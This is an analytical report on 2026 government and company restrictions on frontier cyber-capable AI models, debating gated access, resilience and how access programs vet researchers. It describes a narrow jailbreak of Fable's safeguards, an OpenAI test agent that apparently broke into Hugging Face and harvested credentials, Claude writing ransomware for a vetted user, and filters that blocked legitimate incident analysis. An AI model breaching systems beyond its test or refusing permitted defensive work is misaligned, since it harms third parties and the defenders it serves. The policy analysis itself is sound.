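Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to people cited in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026), co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, while chief executive Dario Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction.

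On June 26 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". These were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Earlier that month, about 200 firms had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing. On June 30, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners.

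Fable stayed offline, although it was the edition with more safeguards. This is consistent with the logic of vetting, since officials could investigate a hundred organizations but not everyone who might buy a subscription. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the directive.

By then Anthropic had agreed to work much more closely with the government. It promised designated officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, staff to help with testing and a share of its computing power. Although the order the president had signed four weeks earlier created no approval requirement, Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude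 Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

### The preview of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI launched its new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same day that Mythos came back. At the administration's request, OpenAI gave access to only about 20 partners, each approved individually by the government, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). No American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed list before. OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly, writing that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI had not named any of the partners, so outsiders couldn't judge the choice.

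In this case the government was more cautious than the developer. OpenAI said Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it didn't cross the company's own risk threshold. Supporters of government control would want a second opinion here, because a company can set its threshold too high. But officials published no assessment of Sol to compare with OpenAI's, so it is hard to tell whether the extra caution achieved anything.

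OpenAI complied but said it did not believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", because such a process keeps the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and foreign partners who need them. The company called the preview a short-term step toward a broad release in the following weeks. OpenAI's own access programs, such as the one for GPT-Rosalind, also keep tools from people who could use them well, so part of its objection must be about who controls the list of approved users.

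OpenAI's participation was formally voluntary, but the company agreed two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's product offline. The Next Web observed that it was getting harder to tell cooperation from compliance.

### Whether the shutdown had a factual basis

Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University and former security chief at Facebook, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action against Fable. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't already present. He said the action was about the dumbest thing the administration could do if it wanted to beat China. Stamos works for Corridor, an AI security company, and was not speaking for Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026),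 which reported his remarks, also says that a broad group of technology experts criticized the government.

Anthropic's tests support him. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws that Fable had found for Amazon. Every model Anthropic tried, even the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. It also wrote that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If all this is right, the directive denied attackers very little that they couldn't get elsewhere.

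The government still had some reason to worry. If one team can get slightly past a safeguard, another may get further, and Anthropic itself thinks someone will probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Officials treated the bypass as sufficient grounds for a shutdown. Anthropic thought they should also have asked what the bypass gave an attacker that weaker models didn't. It warned that the government's standard would halt new releases by every developer, because probably none of them can prevent every narrow jailbreak.

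Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for scoring jailbreaks. A jailbreak would score higher if it let attackers do much more than existing tools allow, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use and was easy to find. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. A shared scale would give officials a clearer basis for acting, although the companies it would restrain are writing it.

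Officials may also have had secret evidence, in which case the government knew something companies didn't. But Anthropic says it received only a verbal account of a narrow jailbreak. When the grounds for a decision stay secret, neither outsiders nor the company that has to fix the problem can tell whether the decision was well informed or mistaken.

### Nationality as a test of trust

The directive sorted people by citizenship, which is weak evidence of whether someone would misuse a hacking tool. It would have allowed an American criminal access, but it excluded Anthropic's foreign engineers and, by its terms, the British staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

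There are still reasons to use nationality. A hostile government can put pressure on its own citizens and companies, and American police and courts can more easily reach people in the United States. The US government also already had export controls, so it could act within hours instead of waiting for Congress. But these controls suit a shipment of chips better than an online service with hundreds of millions of users, whose email addresses and credit cards don't reveal their citizenship. The law firm Greenberg Traurig concluded in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies now had to consider internal controls for assessing their users' nationality. Checking everyone's passport would be slow and intrusive, and wouldn't reveal a user's intentions.

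When officials let Mythos return on June 26, they approved organizations rather than individuals. An organization's home country is much easier to establish than an individual's, and officials can also ask what the organization does and how it protects its systems. But the first list was entirely American, while Glasswing had members abroad. A flaw in software maintained in Germany or Japan can endanger American users too, so leaving out foreign defenders also harms the United States.

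The problem would remain even if governments dropped formal nationality rules. Officials in Washington can call a university in Ohio more easily than a laboratory in Nairobi. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told TIME in April that "legitimate" researchers are harder to define outside American institutions, and that this raises concerns about fairness to scientists abroad.

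### Political leverage and the government's reply

Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the administration when the directive arrived. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop working with the company, which he called "radical left" and "woke". In March the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Anthropic sued. According to a Politico report that Bove cites, Amodei had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The company had just filed to go public, so a government that could switch off its main product at any moment had considerable power over it.

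None of this proves that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic. It also restricted OpenAI, which had a less contentious relationship with the White House, and it let Anthropic's models return once the company changed its safeguards. Relations with Anthropic had improved in the spring, when the White House described a meeting with Amodei about Mythos as productive and the NSA reportedly began using the model. But the government gave Anthropic no written evidence and no published standard to meet, so nobody could rule out a punitive motive. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the administration was deciding company by company who got new models, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

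The administration replied in general terms. Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass said that officials had worked diligently to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security", and the White House said it was still collaborating with the developers. Sacks, who by then co-led Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Amodei, who he said had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks conceded that there was "some truth to it". He had a point about consistency, since a company that calls its own model too dangerous for the public should expect officials to take an interest. But his remark doesn't explain why the government acted against Fable, the version with safeguards, or why it chose nationality as the test.

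Anthropic objected to the process as well as the evidence. It wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process that is set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". Leahy and Trahan could agree with most of that. The June episode is therefore strong evidence against giving officials unlimited discretion, but much weaker evidence against government control under a good law.

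### What the bills before Congress would change

By December 2026 Anthropic was again admitting Mythos users through its own verification programs, with government review for the highest cyber tier. Federal rules on releasing new models were still mostly voluntary. In September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed a nonbinding accord under which internal and external auditors would assess safety.

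Members of Congress want to replace this with law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article for the newsletter Transformer, compares three major proposals: the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Two narrower bills would give similar powers to other agencies.

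| Bill and sponsors | Who examines a model | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organizations | Withhold the approval a developer needs before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block a release and issue emergency orders to halt |
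| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent verification organizations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | The NSA, within 30 days plus a possible 30 more | Generally make deployment depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | No review before release; developers report serious incidents | Order a slowdown or shutdown through the Department of Homeland Security |

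The MONITOR Act comes closest to what happened in June. Hashim and colleagues write that its licensing system would in effect formalize the Trump administration's approach. But the legal basis would be very different, because a developer would know in advance that it needed approval and from whom.

Gottheimer's bill deals with another weakness of the June directive, which had no end date. US officials told Anthropic only that they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their concerns. Under his bill, according to MeriTalk, a developer could release its model if the government failed to finish the review on time. That would protect companies from indefinite delay, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by missing a deadline.

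The Kill Switch Act shows how much a law's coverage depends on its definitions. It would apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A newly launched model might not have earned enough to be covered, even if it were the most dangerous one available.

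All five bills mainly concern whether a developer may release or keep running a model. None of these accounts describes rules for deciding whether a particular scientist, hospital or security firm deserves access. If a regulator approved a model for vetted users only, someone would still have to write the criteria and check the applicants, and that work could easily fall to the developer again.

The bills will also be hard to enact. Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump has encouraged "self-policing" and, AP reports, has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three major proposals with sponsors from both parties. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, but the Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power to halt a model almost immediately. Officials could therefore again shut down a model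 before most of the rules meant to guide them were in force.

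## The case for broad access and stronger defenses

Developers and members of Congress disagree about who should control access to dangerous models, but both want someone to control it. A third camp expects attackers to get equivalent models whatever any one company or government decides, so it would put most of the effort into patching software, defending hospitals and preparing for outbreaks, and would give as many defenders as possible the best tools for that work. Its members disagree about how open the models should be.

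### The Stimson Center's argument

The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, made this case in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* on June 29, 2026, while Fable was still offline. The think tank accepts that Mythos turned long-predicted cybersecurity risks into actual ones and that a serious reckoning was due.

Stimson thinks restricting access can work only in the short term, because other developers will catch up. It expected an open-weight model with the same risky abilities within a year, and foreign companies beyond US oversight could build closed ones. Restricting open models too wouldn't solve this, since American rules don't stop developers abroad from publishing theirs. Such restrictions would also reduce US influence in the many non-Western countries that use open models because they are cheap and easy to adapt.

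Stimson argues that restricting access takes time, money and attention away from defense. Mythos finds flaws, but the organizations that have to install the repairs often couldn't keep up with the reports they already had. Stimson proposes streamlining patching and considering tools that detect break-ins by unusual behavior, which can work even when the flaw was unknown. The administration had instead proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. Stimson also objects that restriction concentrates power in a few companies and agencies.

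Stimson concedes that temporary restriction "may have been the right choice for Mythos" because it was the first model of its kind. Anthropic similarly defended its restriction as a way to gain time. But Stimson objects to making restriction a general policy, which less friendly companies could later use to control who gets AI and what answers they receive.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that restriction takes resources from defense. Anthropic subsidized defensive work through the same program that restricted Mythos, and Stimson doesn't show that vetting had anything to do with the proposed cuts at CISA. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give a more convincing account in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). A president can act alone to restrict a company, and doing so is morally satisfying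 because the burden falls on whoever created the risk. Resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies and institutions, so a government that is bad at this work will be tempted to restrict models instead.

Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reach a similar conclusion in *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (CyberScoop, 2026). AI companies can find flaws and write patches, but it is harder to install those patches on fragile, understaffed systems that have to run continuously. Ji and Lohn want the government to lead that work by measuring how exposed the country is, testing systems under attack and shortening recovery times.

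### Whether a restriction reduces risk

The June shutdown angered many of the people it was supposed to protect. Alex Stamos, who had seen no factual basis for it, organized an open letter against the controls. Fortune (2026) reported that about 100 security professionals had signed, including some from Nvidia, Google and Adobe. The signatories argued that taking the best tools from defenders without good reason was dangerous while adversaries were advancing quickly.

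In *Why Restricting AI Code Security Tools Is the Wrong Answer*, published by the software security company Veracode, one signatory proposed judging any such restriction by whether it reduces risk or mainly slows down the people trying to make systems safer. Showing that a model can do harm isn't enough to justify restricting it, because password crackers, debuggers and cryptography can do harm too. Defenders also can't simply switch to another model, because they have built contracts, procedures and record-keeping around one supplier.

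The June directive does badly on this test, because weaker public models could reproduce the results that had alarmed officials. The original limit on Mythos does better. The model was well ahead of the trend at writing exploits in outside evaluations, and many of the companies whose software most needed repair got access. Fable's filters had mixed effects. Blocking exploit writing denies attackers something useful, but sending a question about protein to a weaker model made nobody safer. Veracode has a commercial interest here, because it sells code-scanning tools that it says don't depend on whether a model will help with security, but the test is still sensible.

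In July, a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, showed that poorly targeted safeguards can hinder defenders. An AI agent got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company then had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that commercial models blocked this work because their filters couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Because it ran the model on its own machines, the analysis didn't send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

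The attacker was a combination of OpenAI models, including one OpenAI hadn't released. Researchers there had apparently let an agent attack Hugging Face by accident during a test. Vetting customers wouldn't have prevented this, but stronger defenses at Hugging Face would have helped no matter who was attacking.

AI researcher Andrew Ng concluded in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that open models make defense easier. Hugging Face was more cautious and said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. Approval to use a less restricted commercial model might also have helped, but only if the company already had it, because a company can't wait for an application to go through while an attacker is inside its network.

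### More people looking for faults

The security technologist Bruce Schneier objected in April to how few people could use Mythos. In *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an essay written with David Lie, he said that Anthropic appeared to be acting responsibly, but he thought fifty companies could not replace the expertise of the whole research community.

Schneier argued that models work best on code that resembles their training data, such as major browsers and Linux, so Mythos was probably weaker on medical devices, industrial control systems and regional banking software. An attacker who understood one of those systems could supply the missing knowledge and use the model's reasoning to break in, while the specialists who might have found the flaw first had no access. Schneier wanted structured access for academics and such specialists, with funding for those who needed it. Anthropic moved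 partly in this direction in June when it added organizations in power and healthcare.

Schneier also wanted independent audits and more data, including the model's false alarm rate. He was right to be wary of the early figures. Anthropic had reported that security contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89% of about 200 cases, but a larger check it published in May confirmed far fewer of the model's serious ratings.

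He objected to how narrow the list was and to the secrecy around it, but he did not ask Anthropic to make Mythos widely available. His essay therefore supports better vetting at least as much as broad access.

Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) applies the argument to software itself. When code is open, a community can share the work of detecting flaws, verifying them, coordinating the response and distributing patches, all of which would otherwise fall to one vendor. Keeping code secret also protects a vendor less than it used to, because AI can help outsiders reconstruct how a program works without seeing its source code.

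The backlog that Project Glasswing created for volunteer maintainers shows a limit to this argument. If thousands more people had been given the model, the maintainers would have received even more reports, including duplicates. Broad access helps most when the people who find a flaw can also fix it, or when they know a system that nobody else has examined.

### Restrictions that outlast their reason

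Opponents of gating often cite the US government's attempt to control strong encryption in the 1990s. The government restricted exports, proposed back doors that would let officials read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. According to Veracode, the export rules weakened products and hurt American companies but did little to stop determined adversaries. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

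The comparison is only partly fair, because encryption mainly protects the people who use it, while an exploit's main use is to break into a system. A closer precedent is the fuzzer, a program that finds flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that such tools have for years been better at detecting flaws than any unaided human. Anyone can download them, and they became a core part of defense. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes in technology hurt people before defenses caught up. For a time, for example, 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines.

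Kapoor and Narayanan also worry that restrictions on AI would have to keep growing. Controlling nuclear weapons was at least somewhat feasible because they need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. But the techniques for building AI are well known, so a government determined to contain a dangerous ability would eventually have to restrict open-weight models, limit hosted services and license new releases. If containment were the main defense, one breakthrough that made training much cheaper could undo it.

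Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* why restricting access to dangerous AI abilities gets harder over time. The best model in the world keeps getting more expensive to train, so governments can keep track of the few companies able to build it. But misuse depends on a model reaching a given level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack the power grid, and the cost of matching any given level falls quickly. Toner compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land.

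Google and Anthropic soon loosened some of their restrictions in 2026, but OpenAI kept GPT-Rosalind limited to eligible organizations, so whether restricting access will become routine is still unclear.

### What each version would do with Mythos

The most open policy would have been to publish Mythos's weights in April. Researchers could then have studied and retrained the model, and security teams could have run it privately, but nobody could have withdrawn it. Nathan Lambert, who defends open models in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, guessed that a model of that size might need about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at roughly $10,000 a day. That cost would have kept most teenagers from running it, but not a well-funded criminal group or a government. But Lambert also welcomes the delay before open models match closed ones, and accepts that hacking might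 become a red line beyond which publishing weights is morally questionable.

A second policy is public release with safeguards, which Anthropic adopted with Fable in June. Applying it to Mythos in April would have meant waiting because, according to Anthropic, nobody had yet built good enough safeguards. Once they exist, ordinary users get most of the model's benefits and the developer can still close accounts. But the safeguards also block legitimate security workers whose requests look like attacks, as happened at Hugging Face.

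The developer could instead have announced in April that defenders would have Mythos to themselves for a fixed period, perhaps three months, and that everyone could use it afterwards. The rationale comes from Toner's idea of an "adaptation buffer", the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance and its spread. She wants governments and companies to use that time for large, urgent defensive projects, though she doesn't propose a fixed deadline. A set date would stop a developer from extending the restriction indefinitely, but the developer would have to guess how long repairs would take. In Glasswing's first weeks, repairs lagged far behind discoveries.

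The fourth option is to let approved scientists download a model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes basing each model's openness on how safe its developer can show it to be. Most models could stay open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but offered clear scientific benefit, only credentialed researchers could download it. The report borrows this arrangement from biomedical databases such as UK Biobank, which admit approved users and hold them to security standards. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights.

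Under this plan, a university laboratory could have run Mythos on its own computers, examined its internals and kept its data private. Anthropic's vetted customers can't run the model themselves or examine its internals. The laboratory could also have removed the safeguards, and a single leak would have made the release permanent. Verified download therefore still depends on vetting, and a mistake in choosing a user would be harder to correct than under structured access. Özcan and colleagues write that a model nobody can release safely "must not be released at all", and they acknowledge the costs of running such a system.

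### What supporters of gating reply

Supporters of gating can accept almost everything Toner says about adaptation and still favor restricting a new model, because the restriction helps create the buffer. Toner partly agrees. She favors limited efforts to delay the spread of dangerous abilities but opposes trying to prevent it indefinitely. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI*, wrote that a delay might be useful if people spent it working out what to do, but he doubted that any institution could organize this on the scale required.

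They can also point out that an attacker may need only one unpatched flaw, whereas defenders have to find and fix many. Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* concludes that AI speeds up patching too, but that attackers still benefit more because patching has limits. If so, releasing a model to attackers and defenders at the same time would help attackers first.

The security researcher Joshua Saxe disputes this in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*. He argues that attackers could already break into most networks when they chose to. If a shortage of new flaws had been holding them back, AI should have caused a visible surge in successful attacks, but he had seen none by June. Defenders have far too few people for their work, so he thinks they would gain more than attackers from AI agents that find and repair flaws. He wants as many defenders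 as possible to have access to frontier models, including junior engineers, graduate students and hobbyists.

Saxe's evidence, the absence of a surge, counts against the most alarming predictions because other capable models were already public. But Mythos had been restricted since April, and Fable had been available for only three days before the shutdown, so the restrictions Saxe opposes could be part of the reason there was no surge. He says he would support locking down a model if the evidence changed, though by then attackers might already have done serious damage.

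### Harms that defenders can patch and harms they can't

The resilience argument works best for software that updates itself. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) expect defenders to win eventually in phones, browsers and major internet services. They are less hopeful about cars, electrical transformers and old banking and airline systems, where slow patching could lead to a few years of constant hacks.

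Defense is harder still in biology, because a vaccine against a new germ has to be developed, tested, manufactured and delivered to each patient while the germ copies itself. Moulange's *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* summarizes a study by the research organization RAND that found five important differences between attackers and defenders in biology. Four favor attackers, including speed of spread and cost. The fifth is defenders' better access to resources, which *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* says may soon shift as the technology becomes easier to get. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* adds that dangerous biological abilities are harder to observe and measure than hacking, so a developer might not know when the time to prepare had begun.

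Kapoor and Narayanan still prefer resilience in biology. Someone with instructions from a model also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can act at each point by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. An article in Lawfare also supports resilience, but it argues that prevention cannot be the only strategy because the barriers have fallen far and are still falling. If the other barriers are falling, though, it matters more whether a model gives dangerous help, which is also a reason to restrict the model.

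Some defenses work against many germs at once. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring and developing broader vaccines, and *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* recommends air disinfection and rapid tests. Governments could start on all of these now without restricting any model. But some would take years, and a head start of a few months would help little. A biological restriction might therefore have to last much longer than one on a hacking tool, even though it would become steadily harder to maintain if Toner is right about falling costs.

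## What counts as evidence that a researcher can be trusted

If a restriction on a biological model has to last for years, someone will have to keep deciding which scientists to admit. The gatekeeper wants to know whether an applicant would use the model to hurt people, but nobody can observe that in advance. Trusted access programs instead check things such as an applicant's passport, employer or published work.

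An applicant's requests often don't reveal intent either, especially in biology. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. In one, a user wanted help with a grant application for research to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade the immune system. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic didn't know whether anyone intended to turn the results into a weapon, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

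Anthropic concluded from these cases that filters can't reliably identify intent in highly technical work, and that the only safe way to offer the strongest biological abilities is through programs for trusted users. But the people in these cases were working scientists, and at least one was doing research backed by a credible institution. Their credentials resemble those of the people such programs are meant to admit. Vetting gives the gatekeeper more information than a single request does, but it still doesn't reveal the researcher's intent.

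### Six kinds of evidence

The programs at Anthropic and OpenAI draw on six kinds of evidence: identity, institutional affiliation, track record, stated purpose, security controls and legal accountability.

Checking identity means confirming that the applicant is a particular person or a registered organization. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, which an outside company, Persona, collects and holds. An organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number. These checks make it harder to return under a new name after a ban. Within weeks of being banned, the people who ran the platform behind the chikungunya request were using subscriptions registered to new identities. But a verified name doesn't show who is using the account. Anthropic found that another account was being used to resell access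 to more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them had Claude draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour.

An institutional affiliation suggests that supervisors and colleagues might notice if something were wrong. Even for a subscription plan for scientists, Anthropic requires the person registering to be a principal investigator (the head of a research group) or someone of similar rank at an academic or nonprofit institution. But affiliation reveals little about the institution's aims. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, which employed thousands of researchers. Most thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Ken Alibek, its former first deputy director, described colleagues who learned the real purpose only after they were promoted into an inner circle. A scientist who hadn't yet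 been told could answer every question on an application honestly and still be working on a weapon.

A track record is past work that other people can confirm, such as papers, professional certificates or public credit for finding a software flaw. It is good evidence of skill and gives the applicant a reputation to lose, but it is weaker evidence of honesty. One criminal in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. A reviewer would have counted those payments in the applicant's favor.

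The stated purpose is what the applicant says they will use the model for. A reviewer can compare it with the applicant's job and, later, with what they do. But lying is easy. A user in China who was drafting the specification for an anti-torpedo weapon posed as an American defense manufacturer. Even a true answer may not be enough. Another researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom toxins to find painkillers and antidepressants. Looking for medicines in venom is reasonable, since scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril from a snake venom component that Anthropic cites, but the atlas also covered molecules that cause paralysis.

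Security controls are the measures that keep other people from using an approved account. In one of the break-ins Anthropic investigated, attackers stole a company's API keys, the codes that let a program use a model in the customer's name. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A key that expired after seven days would have been useless for most of that time. But good controls are not evidence about what the applicant plans to do, since a well-run weapons laboratory would also have excellent controls.

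Legal accountability means that someone can be sued, fined or prosecuted if access is misused. It gives a company with money and a reputation a strong reason to supervise its staff. It does much less to deter someone who expects never to be identified, or whose government ordered the work.

These kinds of evidence work better in combination. An impostor can easily invent a purpose but will struggle to produce ten years of published research to match it. The main exception is a state program, which could supply real scientists, a real institute, tight security and a plausible medical project. Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programs. Vetting is therefore probably better at stopping impostors and lone criminals than at stopping the best-resourced adversaries.

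### The comparison with banks

Banks also can't see what a customer intends to do with an account, so they use know-your-customer rules. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compared these rules with Anthropic's early vetting of security workers, which he had just been through.

The rules for banks have three parts. A bank first verifies that a real identity is attached to the account. It then works out what the customer's normal activity should look like so that it can spot anything unusual. Finally, it examines high-risk customers more closely and keeps monitoring them. Helton matched the first part to Anthropic's requirement that security work come from a verified person or organization, the second to the filters that reject suspicious commands, and the third to Anthropic's extra review of people who do offensive security work.

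The second match is the weakest. A bank can notice when a shop suddenly receives large transfers from abroad, but a penetration tester's ordinary work already looks like an attack. Filters that react to dangerous commands don't show what is normal for a particular customer. To judge that, a developer would need to know which systems the tester had permission to attack and when.

Banks and AI developers also differ in who bears the risk. According to Helton, American law made banks liable for what criminals did with their money, even if a bank had chosen not to look. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own vetting rules, and Helton couldn't tell whether Anthropic meant its rules to improve safety or to protect itself in court. He expected the first lawsuit to show whether the rules were worth having. A bank can also sometimes freeze stolen money, but a developer that closes an account can't take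 back an exploit the customer has already saved.

Helton also found that approval didn't guarantee good behavior. Anthropic admitted him within days, on terms that still forbade ransomware (programs that lock files until the victim pays), but Claude then wrote some for him. That was in April, when the program had a single level, and Anthropic has since divided it into three.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

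By December 2026 Anthropic was asking for more evidence at each higher level of the program. Defense Access, the lowest tier, is the only one open to individuals, including independent researchers, volunteer maintainers and bug bounty hunters. They show a photo ID, describe their security work and accept the terms. Anthropic doesn't list a certificate, publication or reference among the requirements. It aims to answer within two days.

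Every tier includes Mythos. In April, only about 50 organizations could use Mythos Preview. Eight months later, an individual with a passport and a paid subscription can apply to use its successor for defensive work.

An organization applying for Defense Access also has to attest that its staff log in with multi-factor authentication and that it replaces its API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, the login method must also resist phishing, and long-lived keys are no longer allowed. On a Team plan, every user gets access automatically. Anthropic verifies the organization and the applicant, so it largely trusts the employer's judgment about everyone else.

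A red team is a group that attacks its own side in order to find weaknesses. Only organizations can apply for Red Team Access, and the proof depends on what kind they are:

- A company's own red team has to show that the company runs a serious security program, for example with a certificate from an outside auditor or a paid bug bounty program at least 12 months old. It names its leader, gives its approximate size and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also needs certified testers, public work such as conference talks, or a redacted test report.
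- A government red team provides the same information about its people and its tests, but not the proof of a wider security program.
- A security or testing firm needs just one credential in its own name. This can be a recognized testing accreditation, full membership in an international forum of incident response teams, or a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalog of known vulnerabilities. Authority to assign CVE numbers also counts.
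- A smaller testing firm without any of these must have been registered for at least a year, advertise its services publicly, employ at least two certified testers and provide evidence of client work from the past 12 months.

Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee approval. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry or a certificate issuer's page, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. It aims to decide within two weeks but was taking longer in December because of high demand.

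The security requirements also become stricter. Staff must use company accounts and devices, and the organization must run background checks and control what leaves its network. API keys must be disabled in the developer console, and everyone with access must belong to the team named in the application. These precautions are sensible, but the organization itself attests that it follows them. A background check can reveal a conviction but miss that an employee has recently run into debt or been recruited by a criminal group.

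For Specialized Access, applicants must show that they have permission to test critical systems and explain which tasks they can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify, because most of a grid operator's work is defensive. The organization must also meet all the middle tier's requirements, use a single company login for its services, and protect its devices against malicious software.

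Anthropic reviews each of these applications in depth with the US government and sets no target for how long that takes. The government thus helps decide on individual applicants, a role that the bills before Congress don't describe. It could provide intelligence that Anthropic lacks, but the program doesn't specify what officials look for or what happens if they and Anthropic disagree.

A security firm admitted to any of the tiers can at first use the model only on its own systems. To serve clients, it needs separate approval for each service or product. Clients may receive finished work but can't send requests to the model or see its raw answers. Without this rule, one approved firm could pass the model's abilities on to hundreds of customers whom nobody had vetted.

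Most of the evidence in the upper tiers shows that an applicant is competent and does this work for a living. Competence matters because an unskilled tester can break a client's systems by accident. But a certificate in offensive security shows that its holder knows how to break into computers, which a skilled criminal also knows. The requirement that someone with authority approve every test comes closer to separating legitimate testers from criminals, because permission is the legal difference between a test and an attack.

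### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began its equivalent for security work on February 5, 2026, two months before Glasswing. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a framework based on identity and trust, which OpenAI piloted with GPT-5.3-Codex, then its strongest model for cybersecurity. The company recognized that its filters might obstruct honest security work, and hoped that knowing more about users would let it relax the filters for people it could trust.

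Researchers and teams who needed still more capable or permissive models could express interest in an invite-only program. This gave the scheme two levels, like a simpler version of Anthropic's present tiers. An invitation leaves more to the company's discretion than a list of accepted proofs does. That discretion is useful when an excellent researcher has an unusual career, but someone who is never invited can't tell which evidence was missing.

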